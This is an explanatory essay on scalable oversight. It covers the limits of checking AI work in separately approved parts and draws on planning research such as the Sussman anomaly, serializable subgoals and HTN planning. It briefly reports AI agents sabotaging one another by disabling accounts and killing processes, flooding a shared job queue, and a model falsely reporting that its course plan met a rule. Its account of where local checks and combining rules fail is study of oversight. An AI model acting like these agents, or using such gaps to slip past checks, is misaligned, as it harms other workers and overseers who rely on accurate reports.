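# Interacting subgoals and the limits of checking AI work in parts

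## Why overseers split work up and how the parts can interact

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work that is too large or too hard for them to check directly. Many of these methods split a job into subtasks, have a checker pass or fail each one separately, and use a rule to combine those verdicts into a verdict on the whole. This saves a lot of labour, but it breaks down when the subtasks affect one another. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, have studied the same problem since the 1970s, calling it goal interaction.

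Subgoals can interact even in ordinary office work. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) describes a review of a company's software subscriptions that ends with a recommendation to renew, renegotiate or cancel each contract. It divides the review into eight steps: find the contracts and the finance workbook, establish the budget target and notice periods, list the active subscriptions, pull usage figures, put the prices on a common footing, flag tools that few people use, look into odd cases, and write the recommendation. If almost nobody opens a cheap tool and cancelling it closes the budget gap, a checker who compares spending with usage will approve the cancellation. But if another tool that the company is keeping needs the cancelled one for an integration (an automatic link between two programs), the integration will silently stop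 working, even though every figure the checker looked at was right. Looking into odd cases is meant to catch this problem, but it only helps if the findings reach whoever decides on the cancellation.

The subscription review is hypothetical, but Ritchie and colleagues found very similar failures when they compared runs of a language model before and after extra training. In one task, the model had to plan a course schedule using only second-year courses. Before the extra training, it noted the rule and correctly ruled out a course called STAT1010. Later, while repairing an overloaded semester, it put STAT1010 back in and reported that every course met the rule. In a software task, it replaced some old routines with new ones and confirmed that the new ones were available, but didn't fix code elsewhere that still called the routines it had removed. The researchers chose these cases for clarity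 from 103 tasks that the model failed before the training and passed after it, so the cases show that the failure happens but not how often.

### Too much work, and work that is too hard

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote two definitions of the oversight problem in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on the scarcity of people's time, defining the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI models. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, so the limit is human skill rather than time.

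Bodkin and colleagues expect overseers to run out of time long before they run out of skill, and figures from Anthropic support this. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read those lines, so the raw count is probably what matters for oversight.

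In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) are concerned with scarce skill, and they call some tasks "beyond human scale". One of their examples is managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can't do this, or understand enough of it to judge how well an AI system is doing it. Waiting to see how things turn out is possible in principle but very slow. The paper puts the delay at ten years for a comparison of two public transit designs.

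The transit case shows why splitting is appealing. One assistant estimates the costs, another works out which groups of passengers each design would serve, a third looks for risks, and a person weighs up what they report. If a piece is still too hard, someone can split it again. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this as the general method, with the splitting continuing until a human could reliably oversee each piece. Splitting also lets several people check at once, an overseer short of time can check only a sample of the pieces, and a failed check shows which piece needs redoing.

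Three proposals for scalable oversight depend on dividing work in this way. Factored cognition splits a hard problem into many small tasks, each done by someone with little context. Its central hypothesis, which the course summary *AGISF Week 4* describes as still open, is that people who never see the big picture can solve difficult problems together. Amplification answers a question by delegating subquestions to copies of an assistant, which may delegate further. Christiano and colleagues then train the assistant to reproduce the whole system's answers. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges a small part of the argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) expect a single line of argument between strong opponents to be good evidence about all the arguments the two could have had.

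Much less is known about how well any of this works in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls decomposition a core strategy for scalable oversight but says such frameworks have had limited empirical validation. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. However, some existing systems divide a job among several AI agents, and most of the observed failures described below come from them.

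### States, subgoals and separable objectives

Most of the terms used here come from planning research. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. For example, the cheap tool is active, the integration works, and spending is $400 over target. An action changes the state. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. Cancelling the tool might have the precondition that the notice period is still open, and its effects include cutting spending by $400 and breaking the integration.

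A subgoal is a condition that must hold for the work to reach its overall goal, such as "spending is within target" or "every tool we keep still works." A subtask is a piece of work that goes to one worker or model and whose result can be checked separately. A local check is a verdict on one subtask from a checker who does not see the others.

The interface is the information that passes between one subtask and the rest. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 48 test tasks for teams of AI agents, builds its tasks from descriptions that make the interface explicit by listing each subtask's objective, inputs, outputs, and the shared resources it reads or changes. In the subscription review, the interface between gathering data and writing the recommendation might be a table of prices and logins. If that table has no column for integrations, the person writing the recommendation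 will not learn about them. Finally, the combining rule turns the local verdicts into a verdict on the whole, such as "approve if every part passes" or "average the scores."

Whether splitting can work depends on the objective. An objective is separable if scores for each part alone determine its value. Take two parts, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and let V be the value of the whole. If V = x + y, then raising x from 0 to 1 adds one point whatever y is, so one checker can score x, another can score y, and the sum is correct. Now let V = 1 when x and y match and V = 0 when they differ. The best value of x is then whatever y is, so a checker who sees only x cannot tell which value is better.

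Changing how the scores are combined does not help if a better score for a part can never lower the verdict on the whole. This condition holds for sums, weighted averages, thresholds and "every part must pass". Suppose x gets the score f(x) and y gets the score g(y). If f(1) is at least as high as f(0), the pair (1, 0) must be rated at least as high as (0, 0), although their true values are 0 and 1. If f(0) is higher than f(1), (0, 1) must be rated at least as high as (1, 1), which is also wrong. The checkers can avoid this by passing on x and y themselves instead of scores, so that whoever combines them can see whether they match. But that person is then checking the whole, which is easy for two digits but as hard as the original problem for a pair of hundred-page designs.

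Real work often requires separate parts to match. In one MAC-Bench task about a market, AI workers drew up allocations and inspections, and each set was internally consistent. But Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations they should have followed.

### How parts interact

One part can change the conditions on which another relies. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, calls the harmful version a deleted-condition interaction, in which achieving one condition removes, as a side effect, another that the plan will need later. This is also called clobbering, as when the cancelled subscription breaks the integration. Nau focuses on the reverse case, the enabling-condition interaction, where achieving one condition makes another easier to achieve. Helpful interactions like this can also mislead a local check. If renewing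 an expensive contract brings a large discount on a second tool, a checker who sees only the contract will turn down a good deal.

Parts can also draw on the same limited resource, and their combined use can do damage even if no single action does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents managed job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that asked for a slot thirty times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests are reasonable from one agent on a quiet system, so a review of any one agent could easily have found little to object to. A fairly simple fix is to give each part a fixed share in advance, so that a local checker can verify that the part stayed within it. However, this wastes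 some of the resource whenever one part leaves its share unused while another runs short.

Finally, the parts' errors may have a common cause. Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 of them start building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. That was harmless, but mistakes repeat in the same way. If three reviewers each miss a serious flaw 5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it about once in 8,000 cases. If one shared blind spot accounts for all their errors, all three miss it once in 20. Each reviewer is equally reliable in both situations, so studying the reviewers one at a time cannot show whether their errors are independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists shared model weights, training data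 and research methods among the sources of such correlation, and adds that it can make a conclusion badly wrong even when no single piece of evidence is wrong.

This changes how much a second verdict adds to the first. Calling it an interaction is a slight stretch, since neither part affects the other, but the overseer still makes the same mistake of treating parts as separate when they are not.

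### Four questions about any split

Later work can undo what a check approved, because a check describes the state at only one moment. The course-planning model, for instance, had STAT1010 right and later got it wrong. A set of subgoals is serializable if there is at least one order in which a worker can always achieve each subgoal without undoing the earlier ones. Earlier approvals stay valid in that order, but some sets have no such order. For example, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about one another. Any one of them could have finished and passed a check before the next overwrote its work. In practice, they disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which stops the sabotage but cannot satisfy all three instructions.

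Checkers can miss problems when they don't see everything through which the parts affect each other. Chen and colleagues deliberately damaged correct solutions to twelve tasks. One kind of damage left the requested work intact but altered something the agents were required to preserve, such as existing records or a program's existing behaviour. In seven tasks, the damaged result still met all the stated goals, and only a separate check on what should have stayed the same caught the problem. A checker who works from the same information as the worker has a related weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

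Agents in a group may fail to combine what they know, even when they have all the facts between them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models in 17% to 36%.

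How much one wrong local verdict changes the overall verdict depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a job has 100 parts, all sound, and each local check has an independent 1% chance of failing a sound part. If every part must pass, the job gets through only about 37% of the time. Under the same rule, if exactly one part is bad, mistakenly approving it can let the whole job through. Averaging is much more stable, since one wrong verdict shifts the result by at most one percentage point. That stability is a defect in the subscription review, because 99 good decisions about contracts do not make up for breaking a system the company depends on.

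The rule for combining the parts also needs checking, because combining them can take judgment. Christiano and colleagues point out that putting together the answers about two transit designs takes value judgments, for instance about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. Two reasonable rules can also rank the same systems differently. Chen and colleagues scored AI systems both by the average share of goals achieved and by the number of tasks completed in full. Using the model DeepSeek-Flash, a team of agents called Meta-Team achieved 23.9% of goals against 21.9% for a single agent, yet the single agent completed three of the 48 tasks and the team two. A difference of one task, from one run each, is almost no evidence of which system is better.

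Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same step in research on AI safety, where sound individual results could add up to an overconfident assessment. One direct remedy is to check the finished product as well as its parts. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for long AI tasks, compares the final result with the original request, because completing every subtask does not guarantee that the result meets the request. If the system finds a defect, it repairs the faulty piece without redoing the rest. This remedy needs a verifier that can check the whole product, but overseers split work up because they often cannot check it whole.

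## Blocks-world planning and goals that undo each other

A puzzle with three blocks is small enough to check as a whole, which makes it easy to see what separate checks miss. In the blocks world, a standard test problem for planning programs, a planner has to rearrange blocks by moving one at a time, and it can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. The best-known puzzle of this kind is the Sussman anomaly, which *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) uses to show why goals made up of several conditions are hard. Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The planner has to build a tower that meets two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C".

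Suppose the planner starts with "B on C". Nothing is on top of B or C, so it puts B on C in one move. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of the tower. To free A, the planner has to take B off C, which undoes "B on C", and then take C off A. Starting with "A on B" leads to the same problem. C is on A, so the planner moves C to the table and then puts A on B. It then can't put B on C without first taking A off B, which undoes "A on B".

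The plan that works has three moves:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The first move uncovers A, which is a step toward "A on B". The second achieves "B on C", and the third finishes "A on B". The planner therefore has to start on one subgoal, achieve the other, and then finish the first.

### What a check on "B on C" misses

Two different subplans achieve "B on C". The short one moves B straight onto C while C is still on A, and the long one moves C to the table first. A checker who asks only whether B is on C will pass both. If the checker also prefers short plans, they will pick the short one, which is the wrong choice.

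Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and B is on C in three of them. One is the finished tower. Another has A alone on the table and is one move from finished. The third has A at the bottom and is four moves from finished. A planner that takes the shortest route to getting B on C ends up in this third arrangement, where it has achieved one of its two subgoals but is one move further from finishing than when it started.

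The checker could tell the subplans apart by also asking whether anything is on top of A. The interface between the two subtasks is very small, since it consists of only that one extra fact. But the question comes from the other subgoal, "A on B", and a checker who doesn't know about that subgoal has no reason to ask it. Someone who knows both subgoals has to add it to the check.

### Clobbering, from HACKER to Chapman

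*A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes HACKER, a program that kept a library of problem-solving procedures and wrote a new one when none fitted. It first treated subgoals as independent and fixed the resulting bugs afterwards. To catch these bugs, the code it wrote "protected" each subgoal after achieving it (Sussman, 1973, *Progress Report*). A later step that threatened a protected subgoal counted as a bug.

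In HACKER, a "Prerequisite Clobbers Brother Goal" bug occurs when preparing for one subgoal undoes another. HACKER repaired it by swapping the order of the two subgoals, which cannot work in the anomaly because both orders fail. It kept the steps for each subgoal together in a subroutine and could only reorder whole subroutines, so it could not put "B onto C" between the two moves that serve "A on B". According to Chapman, Sussman did give a solution that moved a single step, but he regarded it as a hack.

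Later planners used the hack routinely. WARPLAN and INTERPLAN, both from 1974, moved single steps around, and in 1975 Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH left steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. In *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Minton, Bresina and Drummond give a simple rule for when two steps need an order. They need one if they interact, meaning that one makes true or false something the other needs, or one makes true something the other makes false. All other pairs can stay unordered. A planner that follows this rule never has more plans to search through than one that orders every step, and sometimes has exponentially fewer, though whether it saves time depends on how it searches.

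A plan with an open order is harder to check, because it stands for many plans at once. Ten unordered steps have about 3.6 million possible orders, and a checker who has approved a fact early on wants to know whether it will survive in all of them. Chapman's main result, which also appeared as a journal article in 1987, is an exact test for this. A fact is certain to hold at a given point if it meets two conditions:

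- Some earlier step, or the starting position, is certain to make it true.
- For every step that might come before that point and make the fact false (a clobberer), another step is certain to come between the clobberer and that point and make the fact true again (a white knight).

In the anomaly, a planner might begin with two unordered steps, "B onto C" and "A onto B". The first needs B to be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it, as is true at the start. But "A onto B" might come first and cover B, and there is no white knight to uncover it. The plan fails the test, so the planner puts "B onto C" before "A onto B". "A onto B" also needs A to be clear, so the planner adds "C to the table". That step needs C to be clear, and "B onto C" would cover C, so "C to the table" has to come first. This completes the three-move plan.

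Chapman showed that a program can run this test quickly if every action always has the same effects. For a plan of n steps, it checks roughly n³ combinations of establishing step, clobberer and white knight, or about a thousand for ten steps. But if an action's effects can depend on the state in which it happens, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

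To illustrate the difficulty, he uses a block D that has room for two blocks on top, and a plan with three unordered steps that each put a block on D. Each step needs at least one free space. A checker who compares the steps two at a time finds nothing wrong, because any one step leaves a space for another. But any two steps fill D, so the third can't be carried out. The same problem occurred on a much larger scale when AI agents flooded a job queue with requests that were each reasonable on their own.

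Chapman gives a safe shortcut for shared resources like this. The guaranteed amount is what was available at an earlier point, minus everything other steps might use in the meantime, plus only what they are certain to put back. Here D starts with two spaces and two other steps might each take one first, so zero spaces are guaranteed. The step needs one, so the checker rejects the plan. This rule never passes a plan that runs out of space, though it can reject plans that would have worked.

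Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, found a mistake in another part of Chapman's account. Testing whether a fact holds in every order is computationally easy, as he said, but testing whether it holds in at least one order that a worker could actually carry out is NP-hard, even with simple actions, because a single order has to make every step possible. Suppose one step makes p true and q false, a second makes q true and p false, and a third needs both to be true. One checker finds an order of the first two steps that leaves p true, and another finds an order that leaves q true. Both are right, but they have found different orders, and no order lets the third step go ahead.

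Kambhampati and Nau also point out that writing a plan is different from checking one. Instead of an exact test, a planner can use a stricter, simpler one and keep adding constraints until the plan passes. I think this is the most useful part of the debate for oversight, because an overseer can ask for work in a form that is easy to check. For example, if the planner fixes the order of all the steps, a checker can follow the state from one step to the next and find the overcrowding on D at the third block.

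### Independent, serializable and non-serializable subgoals

How often a checker has to recheck earlier work depends on how the subgoals interact. The computer scientist Richard Korf sorted subgoals into three classes. Subgoals are independent if each action affects progress on only one of them, as when a planner builds two separate towers from different blocks. They are serializable if the planner can achieve them in at least one order without undoing any earlier result, and non-serializable if no such order exists.

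Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, uses Rubik's Cube as his example of non-serializable subgoals. The natural subgoals are to put each small cube, or cubie, in its correct position. But a player generally has to move cubies that are already in place to position the rest, and all the published solutions did this.

Korf also tested whether a player can tell from the number of correct cubies how much work is left. He used a smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has only 3,674,160 positions, so a computer could work out the exact distance from each one to the solution. The average was 8.76 moves. He tried four measures of progress, including the number of correct cubies, and none was useful for estimating the remaining distance. Positions that scored almost as well as the solved cube were further from it than average. An overseer who tracks a project by counting the subtasks that have passed is using the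 same kind of measure, and the count may mean very little when the subgoals are non-serializable.

Korf's remedy is the macro-operator, or macro, a fixed sequence of moves that the solver treats as a single action. During a macro, correct cubies may move out of place, but by the end they are all back and one more is correct. If the solver uses only macros, the subgoals become serializable, and the solution is at most as long as the shortest one multiplied by the number of subgoals. A checker should look only between macros, because the remaining moves of a macro repair any damage visible partway through it. In the subscription review, cancelling a tool and rebuilding its integration elsewhere could be one macro.

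Korf considered the blocks world much easier, because its conflicts come from the choice of subgoals. If the planner adds "C on the table" to the two subgoals in the anomaly, it can build the tower from the bottom up. Of the six possible orders for the three subgoals, only this one is safe however the planner carries out each step. Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld (1994) split the serializable class to capture this difference. Subgoals are trivially serializable if any order works, and laboriously serializable if some orders work but a substantial share do not. The three block subgoals are laboriously serializable, at least for a planner that carries out each step before thinking about the next.

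Choosing better subgoals has a limit, though. Korf notes that any solvable problem becomes serializable if every subgoal is "get one move closer to the solution". But checking whether a move on Rubik's Cube meets that subgoal requires searching for the solution or looking it up in an enormous table.

### Why the class depends on the planner

The same subgoals can be easy for one planner and hard for another. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a tutorial slide, defines trivial serializability relative to the kind of plan a planner produces. Two subgoals are trivially serializable for a planner if the planner can extend every plan it might produce for one of them into a plan for both.

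With the anomaly's original two subgoals, suppose a planner can only add moves at the end. If its plan for "B on C" is to move B straight onto C, it can't then achieve "A on B" without undoing that move. A planner that can insert moves anywhere reaches the three-move plan whichever subgoal it starts with. If it starts with "B on C", it plans "B onto C", then inserts "C to the table" before that move and adds "A onto B" at the end. If it starts with "A on B", it plans "C to the table, A onto B", then inserts "B onto C" between those two moves.

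The more a plan leaves open, the more work it takes to handle. The slide's advice is to choose the planner that commits to the most, as long as most problems remain trivially serializable for it. For an overseer, this is roughly the difference between approving a draft and approving finished work. Other people can still insert steps into a draft, but once a worker has cancelled a contract or deleted a file, everyone else has to work from the result.

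### Working out a safe order

When only some orders are safe, a planner could try to work out the order in advance. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2000) defines two reasons to achieve a subgoal Y before a subgoal X. The order is forced if achieving X first always makes Y impossible. It is reasonable if achieving X first always means undoing X, at least for a while, to get Y. In the anomaly, achieving "B on C" before "A on B" is reasonable because B cannot move while A is on top of it. The order isn't forced, because the planner can always take the blocks apart again.

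Koehler and Hoffmann proved that finding either kind of order is PSPACE-hard, as hard as planning itself, so they use a faster test that finds only some of the reasonable orders. The test checks every action that could achieve Y without undoing X. If each of those actions requires a condition that can't be true while X holds, Y should come first. Their program then sorts the subgoals into an agenda and plans for a growing set of them, which can make planning exponentially faster.

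A correct order still doesn't solve the anomaly. A planner that starts with "B on C" can move B straight onto C and bury A, as before. If it then plans for both subgoals together, it has to move B to the table, C to the table, B back onto C and A onto B, for a total of five moves instead of three. Sussman's design for HACKER included a way to detect this kind of waste. HACKER was to continue working but record whenever it moved the same object twice in a row, as the five-move plan does when it moves B onto C and then to the table, because it should have put the object in the right place the first time.

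### Why single subgoals are usually the easy part

Research on planning width helps explain why the difficulty comes from combining subgoals. The width of a problem is roughly the number of facts that a search has to track together, and the time needed to solve the problem grows exponentially with width. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner estimated width with a simple search. At width 1, the search keeps only new states that make at least one fact true for the first time. At width 2, it also keeps states that make a pair of facts true together for the first time, and so on.

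They split standard test problems into 37,921 problems with one subgoal each. On average across problem types, 37% needed width 1, 51% needed width 2, and fewer than 12% needed more. The search solved over 90% of these problems without information about how close it was to the goal, while two ordinary blind searches solved less than 25%. In the blocks world, getting one particular block onto another never needs a width above 2. But *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) shows that blocks-world problems in general have no such limit unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

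These percentages come from puzzles and delivery problems, so they may not carry over to research or office work. They are still a reason to be wary of local checks, which test subgoals one at a time, because achieving each subgoal on its own is usually easy for planners.

Lipovetzky and Geffner also built a planner that achieves subgoals one at a time, with a better check between them. Before accepting a state, it checks whether the remaining subgoals still look reachable when every action that would undo an achieved subgoal is banned. Suppose it has moved B straight onto C in the anomaly. With taking B off C banned, C can never move and A can never get out, so the planner rejects the state, which a check of only whether B is on C would accept. The planner solved all 50 of their blocks-world problems with an average plan of about 48 moves, compared with 123 for a planner guided by estimates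 of the remaining distance.

However, this check needs the full list of subgoals and a model of what each action does. It also ignores some of the harm that the remaining actions can do, so it can accept a state from which the planner will never reach the goal. The planner can therefore get stuck in problems where some actions are irreversible.

### Serializable subgoals can still take a million moves

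Finding a safe order can be hard when actions can't be reversed, even if the dependencies between components never form a loop. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2003) shows this for problems in which each action changes only one thing, as is common in hardware. The engine controller on NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft was of this kind, but its designers could compute a safe order quickly because its dependencies never formed a loop and it could reverse every action.

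They also give an example in which the order is known and every action is reversible, but the plan is very long. A row of switches starts with all of them off. The first switch can change at any time. Any other switch can change only when the one just before it is on and all the switches before that one are off. The goal is to have only the last switch on. With three switches, the shortest plan is to flip switches 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1, which takes seven moves. With n switches it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 switches need 1,048,575.

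The subgoals are serializable, since the planner can set the last switch first, then the one before it, and so on back to the first, without undoing a switch it has finished with. But the overseer learns very little from these subgoals about how the job is going. At the start, 19 of the 20 switches are already in their final positions, yet the job still needs more than a million moves. The last switch comes on only at move 524,288. The overseer can check each subgoal at a glance, but may have to go through hundreds of thousands of moves to find out what the worker did between two checks.

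### How often an overseer has to check

Independent subgoals are the simplest to oversee. A checker can look at each one once, in any order, as soon as it is finished, because work on the others cannot affect it.

Serializable subgoals need more care, because the worker can avoid undoing earlier results but may still undo them. The model that put STAT1010 back into its course plan may well have had another way to fix the overloaded semester. One check per subgoal is enough only if something prevents the worker from undoing approved results, or at least reports it, as protection did in HACKER. If the subgoals are laboriously serializable, the overseer also has to give the worker a safe order and make sure the worker follows it. It helps to check each time whether the remaining subgoals are still within reach, as the five-move plan shows.

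With non-serializable subgoals, the worker has to break earlier results to make progress, so earlier approvals may no longer be valid. An overseer can recheck everything achieved so far after each new subgoal, but for 100 subgoals this takes 5,050 checks instead of 100. Macros reduce the need for rechecking if the overseer can trust each one to restore what it disturbs.

The alternative is to check the whole at the end. In the blocks world this takes little work, because the overall goal is a list of facts that a checker can go through in one pass after the tower is finished. The checker tests every subgoal in the same final state, so it doesn't matter what the worker undid along the way. But a final check comes too late if the worker has already done something irreversible. It also works only if the list covers everything that matters about the result. For example, it would not show that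 two long designs fit together unless someone had put that on the list and could check it.

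## Hierarchical planning and approved parts that do not fit together

A blocks-world goal is a short list of facts, but people usually assign large jobs as tasks, such as "arrange the venue", and leave the details to whoever takes them on. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning also starts with a few broad tasks. The planner repeatedly replaces them with smaller ones, using prewritten recipes, until only actions remain.

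Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, call a task primitive if a worker can carry it out directly. Like any action, a primitive task has preconditions and effects. Every other task needs a method, which replaces it with a network of smaller tasks and constraints on them. An ordering constraint puts one task before another, and a state constraint requires some fact to hold before a task, after it, or throughout the interval between two tasks. A task can have several methods. For example, a trip to New York can be made by plane, car or train. A solution is a sequence of primitive tasks that the planner can reach by applying methods. The sequence must satisfy every constraint, and each task's preconditions must hold when the task is carried out.

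Suppose a society is organising a conference and can spend at most $10,000. Its first network has three tasks: arrange the venue, arrange the speakers, and publish the programme, which has to come last. The planner chooses the hotel method for the venue, which replaces that task with three steps: get a quote, sign the contract, and pay $6,000. For the speakers, it chooses a mix of local and overseas guests and replaces the task with sending invitations, confirming the talks, and paying $5,500 for travel.

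One checker looks at the venue plan, finds a suitable hotel for less than $10,000, and passes it. Another passes the speaker plan for the same reason. Together the plans cost $11,500. Each checker answered their own question correctly, but the limit applies to the sum, which neither of them saw. With three methods for each task, the totals are:

| Venue | Local speakers, $4,000 | Mixed group, $5,500 | Overseas speakers, $7,000 |
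|---|---|---|---|
| University hall, $5,000 | $9,000 | $10,500 | $12,000 |
| Hotel, $6,000 | $10,000 | $11,500 | $13,000 |
| Conference centre, $8,000 | $12,000 | $13,500 | $15,000 |

Only two of the nine combinations fit. The mixed group doesn't fit with any venue, but the person checking the speakers can't know that without the venue prices.

### When approval at the top is safe

The society's committee might prefer to approve an outline first, such as "hotel and mixed group", and leave the prices for later. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes a property that makes this safe. The property holds if, whenever the job can be done at all, the planner can fill in the details of every sound abstract plan without going back to change it. The conference has this property with a budget of $15,000, because even the most expensive pair fits, but not with $10,000,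 because seven of the nine outlines then can't be completed.

The trouble comes from what the outline leaves out. Bacchus and Yang mostly study hierarchies whose abstract plans ignore some of the actions' preconditions. If the committee ignores "there is enough money left", all nine outlines look fine. A plan that works still works if you ignore a precondition, so if no outline works, the committee can safely give up. An outline that does work is only a candidate, because the full plan may not meet the preconditions it ignored.

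Bacchus and Yang's longer report, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, calls the property a strong requirement that hierarchies don't often meet in practice. It therefore gives each abstract plan a probability p that the planner can refine it to the next level of detail. If p is 0.9 and there are five levels to get through, a planner that never goes back, or an overseer who treats each approval as final, reaches the bottom only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

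Going back to try other outlines improves the odds but takes time. In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, Bacchus and Yang found that planning from outlines saves a lot of search when p is very high or very low, but may save none in between. When p is high, the first outline usually works, and when it is low, bad outlines fail almost at once. In the middle range, a bad outline can survive several rounds of added detail before it fails.

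An outline that can be completed may still divide the work poorly. To complete it, the planner has to find extra actions that fill the gap between each step and the next. If each gap needs four actions and the planner has three choices for each, it has at most 81 sequences to try per gap, or 243 for three gaps. If the gaps interact, the planner has to solve them together, and the maximum rises to 3¹², or 531,441.

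Bacchus and Yang also give a quick test for the property, which a program can run on the descriptions of the actions. If a hierarchy passes and the job has a solution, approval at the top is guaranteed to be safe. A hierarchy that fails may still have the property, but the overseer has no guarantee.

### Subtasks in sequence and subtasks that interleave

If the committee settles the venue before anyone starts on the speakers, the second checker knows how much money is left. The hotel leaves $4,000, so the checker rejects the mixed group. This order can still go wrong if the committee chooses the conference centre, which leaves $2,000. That isn't enough for any of the speaker plans, so the committee has to reopen the venue decision. But the second checker can find the problem at the handover by looking only at the remaining budget.

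If the two organisers work at the same time, each checking the balance and then paying, their checks and payments can happen in six different orders. In two of these, one organiser finishes before the other starts, so the second sees that too little money is left. In the other four, both see $10,000 before either has paid, and together they overspend. The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of steps. Two subtasks of ten steps each can be ordered in 184,756 ways, and one subtask finishes before the other starts in only two of them.

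Forbidding interleaving would rule out some good plans. The venue organiser may need to hold a date at the hotel, wait to hear whether the speakers can come, and then sign the contract. The three-move plan for the Sussman anomaly also interleaves work on its two subgoals.

Erol and colleagues showed that if the steps of different subtasks can interleave, the question of whether any plan exists is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. A program can search until it finds a plan, but if there isn't one it may search forever. If every network puts its tasks in a fixed order, a program can always determine whether a plan exists, although the time it takes may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, or even faster.

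Their proof relies on grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. A method can imitate a grammar rule, since both replace one item with a sequence of others. The proof sets up two tasks, each building a string by its own grammar. One shared fact makes the tasks take turns, and others force the second task to repeat each symbol the first has just written. A plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, and no program can decide whether they can for every pair of grammars.

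It is easy to decide whether one grammar can produce any string at all, but whether two grammars can produce a string in common is undecidable. Every method in the proof has a fixed order, and only the two broad tasks have no order between them.

When tasks run in a fixed order, they can affect one another only through the state at each handover and through facts that have to stay true in the meantime. Erol and colleagues' procedure uses a table that records, for each task, which end states it can reach from which start states while keeping the protected facts true. A local checker would likewise need to know what the subtask starts with, what it has to leave behind, and what it must not disturb. The full table is usually far too big to build, since just 20 yes-or-no facts give about a million states and a trillion pairs of start and end states. But a checker needs only one entry to check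 one finished subtask.

Another way to make the planner's question decidable is to ban methods that can lead a task back to itself, which limits how far the planner can break anything down. The conference meets this condition, as do manufacturing jobs in which workers make components and then assemble them. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) showed that the question also becomes decidable if the planner may insert actions that no method calls for. An overseer who allows this gives up some control over how workers do the job.

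### Checking a finished plan

The committee can catch the overspend by adding two numbers. Sometimes it also matters whether a finished plan follows the permitted methods, which is much harder to check. Erol and colleagues give the example of a traveller without a driver's licence who has to get to New York. A planner given only the destination as its goal might have them take driving lessons first. Someone who finds this unacceptable can write the driving method so that it applies only to people who already have a licence.

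Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that checking a finished plan against the methods is NP-complete. The problem stays NP-complete even if the checker gets the actions in a workable order, the actions have no preconditions or effects, and the methods break tasks down through only two levels.

Checking a plan is hard because the checker must work out which action belongs to which task. In one illustration, the finished plan has 30 actions, six copies each of five kinds, and 20 tasks have to account for them. Two of the tasks each need all six copies of one kind. Six others each need one copy of either of two particular kinds. The remaining 12 each need one copy of any kind. If the first two tasks use up the wrong kinds, there may be no suitable action left for one of the six. A checker has only ten pairs of kinds to try for the first two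 tasks here, but the number of choices grows exponentially in larger cases.

Checking a plan is also easier if every method puts its tasks in a fixed order, because it is then like parsing a sentence, which a computer can do quickly. A list of the methods the planner used helps less. Behnke and colleagues showed that matching the plan to such a list is still NP-complete, because several actions can have the same name. If the conference log has a dozen entries that read "send email", the checker still has to work out which were for the venue.

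The remedy is to have the worker label each action with the exact task it served. The checker can then confirm the match by comparing every pair of actions, or 435 pairs for 30 actions. The worker knew these labels while planning, so recording them takes little effort, whereas a checker may have to search for a long time to reconstruct them.

### Summaries of what a subtask may need

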